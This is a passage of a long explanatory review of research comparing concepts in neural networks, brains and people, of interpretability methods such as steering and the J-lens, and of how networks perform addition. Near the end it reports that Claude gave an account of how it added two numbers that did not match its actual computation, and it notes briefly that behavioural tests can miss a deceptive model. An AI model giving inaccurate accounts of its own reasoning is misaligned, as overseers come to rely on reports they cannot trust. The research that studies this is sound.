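Both studies used the original 1,024 pictures and captions, a small sample for judging how fine the agreement is. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours in much larger collections. Among 1,024 items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be just another vehicle, and the two networks can agree because the sample contains no closer match. Among millions, a vision network may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car, so the two disagree even though both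 choices are reasonable.

For one vision network and one language model, the overlap in an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 in one of 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models didn't show this drop. The overlap between vision and language was also stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1 per cent, which is 150,000 items out of 15 million. So when networks match on an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, "nearest" means something like "in the same broad category".

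Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend Huh and colleagues reported levels off with newer language models, and that agreement falls when a picture can have several captions. They think vision networks and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

### Language models and human judgements

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a fair comparison between a network and people needs a ceiling based on how well people agree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), used such ceilings to study Llama 3, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They gave the model descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After seeing 24 examples of the format, it gave exactly the right word for 89 per cent of descriptions. They took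 its activation just before the answer as its representation of the concept, which avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

One test used a large set of choices by people who saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers used the model's activations to find the two most similar objects, then predicted that people would pick the third. This was right 52.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent, and agreement among people sets the ceiling at 67.7 per cent, so the model covered about 56 per cent of the distance from chance to the ceiling. An older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers scored 43.5 per cent, or about 30 per cent of that distance.

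The model was given only descriptions of the objects, whereas people saw them. Its errors were concentrated in cases where people had chosen by colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the dimensions behind the human choices from the model's activations, the results were again worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. They compare the model to people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

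The model did better when the question specified a feature. People had rated items on 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.82. Two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.95, and adjusting for the disagreement between them raises the model's figure to 0.87. The model did worst on the age of clothing. The activations also placed objects in the right human category, such as animals or food, 91 per cent of the time.

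In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a clearer mismatch. They compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including people's judgments of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash.

To test whether the models had the human categories, Shani and colleagues grouped the items by the similarity of their activations. They then scored how well these groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. All the models beat chance, and the average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat some models a hundred times larger, so size alone doesn't explain how human-like a model's categories are.

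The models matched people less well on typicality. If a model represented "fruit" as people do, the orange should be closer to the category than the squash, but the correlation between closeness and human typicality was below 0.2 for most models. These low correlations don't necessarily conflict with the strong ones that Xu and colleagues found for features, because the two studies measured different representations. The main typicality scores come from the list of numbers a model has for a word at its input, before any context has affected it. Xu and colleagues used activations that the model had computed from a whole description. A model might well represent typicality only in its later layers, so the low correlations are better evidence about how models store words than about everything they represent about fruit.

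Shani and colleagues also argue that models and people make a different trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a way of grouping items by

complexity + β × spread

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group tells you about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's activation and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that matters. The groups derived from the models score better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep less efficient categories because these preserve distinctions that are useful for flexible reasoning.

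The suggestion is plausible, but the score is biased towards the models. It measures spread in a model's own activations, and the usual grouping procedure picks groups that keep this spread small. Human categories weren't formed to be compact in a language model, so they would probably score worse even if people were excellent at compressing what they know.

### Networks and brains

Brain recordings let researchers compare concepts without asking people questions. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them different for each person. They trained a program for each person that turned scans into short lists of numbers, with similar lists for repeated viewings of the same photograph. Treating each list as a point in space, they then looked for a rotation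 that would turn one person's space into another's, without using any photograph that both had seen.

The researchers tested the rotations on 515 new photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method had to find another person's response to the same one. After they combined the rotations into a single shared space, the method ranked the right photograph first 82 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent by chance. So different people's responses to pictures share enough structure to be matched from that structure alone.

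The same study compared people with four artificial networks. For this comparison, the researchers used matched photographs to fit mappings between people and between networks and people. One kind of mapping was a rotation or close to it, and the other could also stretch the space.

| Right photograph ranked first | Rotation | Flexible linear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| From one person to another | 88% | 89% |
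| From the best vision network to a person | 29% | 51% |
| From a small language model to a person | 8% | 11% |

The scores between people serve as a ceiling, and even the best network is well below it. A rotation maps one person's space onto another's almost as well as a flexible mapping does, but a network's space has to be stretched to fit. Much of the information is there, but it is arranged differently. Part of the gap between the networks' scores and the ceiling may be an artefact, because the programs for all eight people shared a design and training that the networks did not.

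Even between people, finding the right photograph didn't require the distances to match exactly. The correlation between two people's patterns of distances averaged 0.63, similar to the results for pairs of networks, although noise in the scans would also lower it.

Xu and colleagues also used brain scans of three people looking at pictures of objects. Llama 3's activations predicted responses in many visual areas, particularly those that respond to faces, places, bodies and objects. In the areas that handle early vision, a set of dimensions derived from human similarity judgements explained more of the response than the language model did. This fits the model's trouble with colour and texture.

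The evidence from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is less clear. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 networks trained on EEG, using recordings of six people who watched three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. To estimate how much agreement would occur by chance, the team shifted one recording in time against the other, because brain activity changes gradually and shuffling the moments would have made the estimate too low. Networks that captured more standard features of the EEG agreed more with EEG networks of other designs, on both nearest neighbours and CKA. They also agreed more with language models given descriptions of the scenes, but only on CKA, which reverses the pattern for pictures and captions. With only six viewers and one television series, it is too early to explain the reversal.

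### Can matching structure tell us what a representation is about?

Suppose two networks each have an activation that both dogs and badly lit horses produce. The networks could get a perfect similarity score, but the activation might mean "dog", in which case they are mistaken about the horses, or "dog or badly lit horse", in which case they are right. Jerry Fodor called the problem of choosing between such interpretations the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026) that similarity scores can't solve it, because the scores record which inputs produce which activations, and that is the same on both interpretations. So the scores can't show that networks represent the structure of reality.

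Landau and Keren prefer theories that tie content to function. Ruth Millikan, for example, held that a state represents whatever it evolved to indicate, so a state that evolved to detect dogs is about dogs even when a horse sets it off. A language model didn't evolve, and neither did Donald Davidson's imagined "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created accidentally by lightning. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory allows that learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. If training corrected a network whenever it mistook a horse for a dog, we would have some reason to say that its activation is about dogs.

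On this view, researchers need to find the states that carry content, work out how they contribute to success and failure, and trace how later parts of the network use them. This demand is fair, and it matters for concepts as well as metaphysics. Xu and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that when a language model writes ordinary text, it may not use the representations they measured.

Landau and Keren also think the finding that size inflates similarity scores confirms their worry, but the two problems are different. By shuffling the captions, researchers can find out whether an agreement is accidental, but not what a non-accidental agreement is about.

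One possible reply comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts. Xu and colleagues appeal to this theory when they say that the relations among a language model's representations approximate human meaning. If they are right, matching the relations at least partly matches the content. But the theory is mainly about inference, which similarity scores capture less well.

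The brain study suggests another partial reply. With enough items, structure alone can determine which points in two spaces correspond, as it did for most of the 515 photographs. If we already know that one person's response is about a particular photograph, the match gives us good reason to say that the other person's corresponding response is about it too. But the match doesn't explain what made the first response about the photograph, so the philosophical problem remains.

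The objection also has little force against the more modest claim that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. Landau and Keren accept this claim as a possible reading of the Platonic hypothesis. The similarity scores are relevant evidence for it, within the limits of the corrections.

### How much agreement, and for which concepts?

Agreement is best established for broad categories of familiar objects, such as animals, food and furniture. Vision networks and language models largely agree on these, and language models group objects roughly as people do. For finer similarities between objects, the best result measured against a human ceiling comes from the odd-one-out task, where Llama 3 got 56 per cent of the way from chance to that ceiling. Agreement is good for many features that people often write about, such as the speed of animals, and poorest for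 colour and texture. The evidence on typicality is mixed.

Much less is known about abstract concepts. Most of these studies used photographs or the names of objects, for which human data are plentiful. Xu and colleagues found that language models could also infer less concrete words from their definitions, but producing the word "betrayal" from its definition is much easier than judging which of two broken promises is the worse betrayal. Xu and colleagues list abstract concepts among the areas that still need study.

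The results also come from models whose activations researchers can inspect, so the comparison by Shani and colleagues left out leading commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Newer models might have more human-like concepts, but neither the flattening trend between vision and language nor the good score of the small model BERT-large suggests that this happens automatically as models improve.

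## What do the two main ways of looking inside a network show?

Similarity scores compare whole sets of representations, but they don't show what a network does with any of them. To find that out, researchers look inside a single network. Some look for patterns of activations that correspond to concepts, while others try to work out the steps by which one pattern leads to the next.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues described this choice in terms borrowed from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thinking through particular nerve cells and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view explains it through patterns of activity across a whole network, and leaves out most of the connections. It is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who modelled memories as such patterns. Zou and colleagues classed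 mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the steps a network computes, as Sherringtonian. Their own Hopfieldian approach, representation engineering, looks for the patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then tries to change them.

### Following the steps

A language model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, summarizes how models do this in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026):

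1. At "Jordan", the model combines the information that the current word is "Jordan" with the information that the previous word is "Michael".
2. Perceptron layers use this combination like the key to a database. They add what the model has stored about Michael Jordan, which includes "basketball" but also "Chicago".
3. At "of", where the model needs a sport, attention retrieves "basketball" from the earlier position.

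The second step happens before the model reaches the word "sport", so the model looks up everything it might need. Researchers use the word "circuit" for the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable step like this, and finding circuits is the typical Sherringtonian project.

### Concepts as directions

Representation engineering relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which every concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. In its example, the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so the activation for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

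Researchers don't know these vectors in advance, but they can estimate them from contrasting inputs. Suppose we want a direction for politeness in a network whose activations have only two numbers. We collect activations for two polite sentences and two rude ones:

| Sentences | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | (5, 1) and (7, 3) | (6, 2) |
| Rude | (1, 2) and (3, 4) | (2, 3) |

Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives the direction (4, −1). To read politeness from a new activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. For example, (6, 4) scores 24 − 4 = 20, and (2, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7. The point halfway between the two averages scores 13.5, so the first activation counts as polite and the second as rude.

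We can also add the direction to an activation, which researchers call steering. Adding it to the rude sentence gives (2, 1) + (4, −1) = (6, 0), which scores 24. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now treat the sentence as polite. Zou and colleagues used a closely related method. They took the differences between paired activations and found the direction along which those differences vary most.

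A direction found this way may include more than the intended concept. Suppose the first number tracks politeness, the second tracks length, and the rude examples happened to be longer. The direction then contains −1 for length, so steering towards politeness also makes the network treat the sentence as shorter. Using examples of equal length would fix this, but real activations have thousands of numbers, and nobody can list every way two sets of sentences differ.

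Simple addition also ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts, so adding the concepts' vectors would give the same sum for both. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks represent order by combining each item with a vector for its position before adding. Suppose A is 1, C is 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Then CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3).

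McCoy and colleagues used formulas of this type, with an extra step that can stretch or rotate the space, to closely approximate the activations of seven language models on the tasks they studied. When they replaced activations with a formula's output, the networks behaved much as before. They could also edit an activation to change the position of a single word. After one such edit to the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formulas also worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This is some evidence that networks have the separable, recombinable abilities that Gareth Evans required of any thinker.

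### How well steering works

In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two of Google's Gemma models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations. But the difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept, so a direction can be good for reading a concept even if it is rather poor for controlling it.

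Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions without contrasting examples. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given token, usually a word, it measures which changes to an activation make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. Suppose raising one number in the activation by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The effects per unit are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Repeating this for every number in the activation gives the direction for "spider" at that layer. They averaged over a thousand texts so that effects peculiar to one text would mostly disappear.

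To read an activation, researchers score it against the direction of every word in the model's vocabulary and list the highest-scoring words. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was prominent in the model's middle layers, though it appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) describes a small rerun on an open 34-layer Gemma model, in which "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24.

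Such swaps often fail. On 50 questions with one unstated step, they produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap could change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia, as expected. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent). Doubling their strength raised this to 101 (53 per cent). The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

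Nanda expects errors in a direction to affect steering more than reading. A J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind, and adding more of it also adds more of the error.

### Information that can be read and information that is used

A probe that reads a concept from an activation shows that the information is there. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates this from three further questions: whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format other parts of the system can use, and whether they do use it. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them much further to make that information easy to read. A rat's brain might record the texture of a maze's walls in a convenient format even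 though this doesn't help the rat find food.

Suppose a network's activation is (x, y), where y is 1 for Spanish text and 0 for all other text, and the next layer computes 2x. A probe can read the language from y perfectly, but changing y never changes the output. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers therefore have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

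Gurnee and colleagues did this with a Spanish passage that never mentions which language it is in. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's activations while it was reading the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
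| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all the tasks. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to questions like the first four but had little effect on the last two tasks. Claude must use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it evidently gets that information from another source. Whether a network uses a representation can therefore depend on the task.

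A network can also use information that a given method doesn't detect. To continue a text with lines of similar length, Claude has to track how many characters each line contains. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

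Interventions can mislead too. Changing a representation may have no effect because the network has a second copy of the information, or it may have an effect because the direction contains some of the answer. For example, the direction for "ant" might include a little of "6", and the model might never compute the animal. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the unstated step, the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model does compute the animal first. Nanda found that the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts in another model, so this evidence may not extend to every question.

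### A small workspace inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues think their lens reveals something like a global workspace. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most brain processes work separately and without our awareness, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that adjust your posture as you read, which you can't observe, with a plan to go shopping, which you can describe and think about. The study is about this kind of access to information and takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

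The candidate for Claude's workspace is the J-space, the part of an activation that a small number of J-lens directions, typically up to 25, can reproduce. It has meaningful contents only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. In the measured layers, it explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. This figure isn't its share of the processing, because variance measures how much activations differ from one input to another, and later layers may respond strongly to small differences and ignore large ones.

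To test how much the J-space matters, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for unstated steps by subtracting averages, much as in the politeness example. They then split each direction into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the expected new answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the much larger remainder. That second rate fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the remainder from changing the relevant J-space contents in later layers.

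Researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a range of Claude's layers. With the widest range, Claude's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. It could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse, and it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

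Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. Nanda reproduced its main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. But he expects the J-lens to miss some of that memory's contents and give false positives, partly because the lens covers only single tokens. For example, a model that splits numbers into digits might still have one direction for "twenty-two", which the lens would miss.

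Nanda adds that the J-lens finds variables (the quantities a model stores) but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order. This is good evidence about the order of the steps, but it doesn't show how the model adds 4 and 17.

Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream. Representations that help with arithmetic and those that help with creative writing might reach the rest of the network by separate mechanisms. They also point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so the unusual influence of these directions is less surprising.

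The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, are more enthusiastic. They suggest that a global workspace may be a general solution that both evolution and training can find. The J-space's capacity of 25 directions is also closer to ours than it seems, because several directions can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time across all its layers, and one or two in any single layer. Estimates for human working memory are typically three or four items.

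Dehaene and Naccache also stress differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps information in its workspace active through loops between regions, while a transformer passes activations forward through its layers. They think successive layers might partly serve the same function as a loop. Their theory also predicts that some brain cells specialise in the workspace, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the model's other processing. If both sides are right, Claude's processing resembles ours in how it makes information available, but not in the mechanism.

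### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should put fewer resources into finding mechanisms and more into representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They also argue that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might have to fit into a paragraph. If such a short explanation were possible, the model could perhaps be far simpler. A short explanation would also leave out exceptions, where the risks often lie.

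The argument from size is convincing against a complete explanation of a large model, but less so against an explanation of a single behaviour. A database can be enormous even if the procedure for looking things up in it is short. Similarly, we can use the three steps that lead to "basketball" to explain how a model retrieves facts without listing the facts. But we can't learn from those steps which facts the model has got wrong, so the objection about exceptions still applies.

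Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from the field. In 2021 researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used other texts. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the Chinchilla model did one task, and the parts they found did worse when the format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations in terms of a few features at a time, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

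These are real failures, but representation engineering has similar weaknesses. A politeness direction found in one set of texts may also fail on another, and in the 2025 comparison an ordinary prompt beat every form of steering through activations. The BERT and autoencoder examples also involve attempts to find features rather than trace steps, so Chinchilla is better evidence against the search for circuits.

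Researchers who look for mechanisms disagree about their goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious programme, which aims at complete understanding, from a pragmatic one, which aims to improve performance on particular safety tasks. They think researchers need to look inside models because tests of behaviour can miss a deceptive one, though they say it isn't clear that current methods would do better. Nanda's defence of the J-lens is pragmatic. He would use it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers would then have to check in other ways. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation, but he thinks hardly any existing method is more reliable.

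The workspace study combined the two approaches. After finding J-lens directions, Gurnee and colleagues searched Claude's weights for the attention units that copy J-space contents from one position to another. They switched off the best 1 per cent of these units in the workspace layers and tested whether Claude could name a concept they had added to its activations. Its success rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off randomly chosen units did not lower it.

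### Familiar concepts and unfamiliar steps

Representation engineering is best suited to finding concepts that we already have. To get a direction for politeness, someone first has to sort sentences into polite and rude ones. The J-lens doesn't need sorted examples, but it can describe an activation only with items from the model's vocabulary, most of which come from human language. If the model had a concept that no human has, the lens might show a few loosely related words, and we might mistake the closest one for the concept's meaning.

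Nanda's team found that Chinese characters for "what does this mean" became active in Qwen when it read ambiguous sentences, and seemed to affect how it processed those sentences. This familiar label may be a rough translation of something more specialised. Researchers can also search for directions without naming a concept first, as they did with AlphaZero, but then they have to work out what the directions mean.

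Searching a network for familiar concepts can therefore make it seem more human than it is, and if we find them, we learn little about how the network processes information. For example, we could find the same representation of "larger than" in both of the card-sorting machines, although they sort in different ways.

Mechanistic interpretability is better suited to finding unexpected steps, because researchers can follow the network's own connections instead of starting from a list of human concepts. But it can make a network seem more alien than it is, because almost any process looks strange when described unit by unit. Nobody has an equally detailed account of how a person completes the sentence about Michael Jordan, and his name may bring both basketball and Chicago to a person's mind too. To show that a network's processing is alien, researchers have to compare it with human processing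 at the same level of detail, but for humans they mostly have error patterns, reaction times and fairly coarse brain recordings.

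## Do networks that share concepts also compute in the same way?

Addition is a good concept for comparing how networks compute. If two systems give the right sums for numbers they haven't seen together, both can add, and any difference must be in how they do it. Researchers have also traced the steps of addition inside several networks, which nobody has done for a concept like betrayal.

### Adding on a clock face

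In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The network used a modulus of 113 and learned only from examples such as 55 + 71 = 13 (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

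A person would probably add 9 and 5 to get 14 and then subtract 12. The network turned numbers into angles instead. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, the angle for 2, so the network never has to subtract 12.

A network can't turn a dial, but it can calculate with the cosine and sine of each angle. For 9 these are (0, −1), and for 5 they are (−0.87, 0.5). The standard formulas for adding angles then give

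cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network finally gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock score 0.87, so a small error could make one of them win. Extra clocks that run at other speeds solve this problem. On a clock with steps of 150° instead of 30°, the scores for 9 + 5 are quite different:

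| Possible answer | Steps of 30° | Steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both clocks, the right answer leads by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda's network combined five.

Before the network learned to add this way, it memorised the answers to its training examples, so it soon got all of those right but failed on new ones. It got nearly all the new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the examples, and only if the training penalised large weights. The researchers switched off different parts of the network and found that the clock method had formed while the memorised answers were still there, and that the penalty then gradually removed those answers. So for a while the network contained both a general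 method and something like Block's table machine. Its answers to the training examples stayed correct while the process behind them changed completely.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues claimed that some transformers learn a different method for the same task. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, give the formulas for both. In the pizza method, the network adds the coordinates of the two numbers instead of their angles. For 9 and 5, this gives

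(0, −1) + (−0.87, 0.5) = (−0.87, −0.5)

which lies in the direction of 7, halfway between 5 and 9. But 1 + 1 also equals 2, and its point lies in the direction of 1, on the opposite side of the clock. All the pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7, and later layers have to give both ends of the line the same answer. Each possible answer has a line of this kind, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

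The pizza method, unlike the clock method, gives a weaker signal when the two numbers are farther apart on the clock. The point for 7 + 7 is 2 units from the centre, the point for 9 + 5 is 1 unit from it, and the point for 10 + 4 is at the centre, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock and cancel out. The numbers 9 and 3 also cancel out but have a different sum, so the network needs a clock at another speed to tell these two pairs apart. We should therefore be able to distinguish the methods by checking whether a network's response weakens in this way.

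Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one supposedly using the clock method and the other the pizza method. They grouped all the units that worked at the same speed instead of studying units one by one. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in such a group, and the points formed the flat disc expected from the pizza method. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the networks use the same algorithm and that the pure clock method doesn't arise naturally in practice.

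*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one algorithm in both kinds of network, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, to add 9 and 5 modulo 12, you can add their remainders after dividing by 3 (0 + 2 = 2) and after dividing by 4 (1 + 1 = 2). The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. These networks used a modulus of 59, which is prime, so they can only approximately group numbers by remainder. For instance, a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four places away.

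This makes the clock and the pizza a doubtful example of two networks that add in different ways. But whether two algorithms are "the same" depends on how much detail we include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that received its two numbers side by side, and its points filled four dimensions instead of two. They treat this as a more general form of the same structure, since flattening it gives the disc. Similarly, the two card-sorting machines use the same method if we say only that they compare and move cards.

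### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition along with everything else in their training text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent.

In all three models, the activation for a number fitted a shape that combines a straight line with four circles. The line records roughly how large the number is. The circles wrap round after 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the circle of 10 records the last digit and the circle of 2 records whether the number is even or odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix, because a line and a single circle would make a spiral. To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each circle:

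| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the steps in most detail in GPT-J. Attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the question. Perceptron layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

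To check that the models use the helix, the researchers replaced activations. If GPT-J reads 20 + 59 and we replace its activation for 20 with its activation for 36, the score for 95 should rise. In tests like this, substituting the real activation raised the score for the new answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Substituting a helix described by nine numbers raised it by 7.21, and a smooth curve of similar complexity raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The helix doesn't explain everything the models do with numbers, since a general-purpose summary of the activations worked better for multiplication by 1.5, division and simple equations.

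These results suggest that separately trained networks can add in similar ways. The three models already had a lot in common, since all are transformers that learned from human text. That may be why the circles of 2, 5 and 10 suit the decimal system so well.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mixture of methods when they traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one path through the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A further path handled the last two digits together. This could partly be the same process described differently, because a circle of 10 provides the last digit, and the line and the circle of 100 provide the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival account, though, in which models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and rely on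 many rules of thumb in particular units.

### Claude's account of its own method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had found no such procedure in its activations.

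Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to calculate by predicting the results of sums. This training did not require the explanation to match the calculation. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) similarly warn in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a model may use one system to write ordinary sentences and an entirely different one to answer questions about whether a sentence is grammatical.

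People misreport their reasoning too. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why anyone would act that way, such as that shoppers prefer better material.

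So Claude's mistake isn't evidence that it has an alien mind. It may even be a rather human mistake, since Claude also gave a common explanation that was wrong in this case. But two systems can both misdescribe how they work without working in similar ways.

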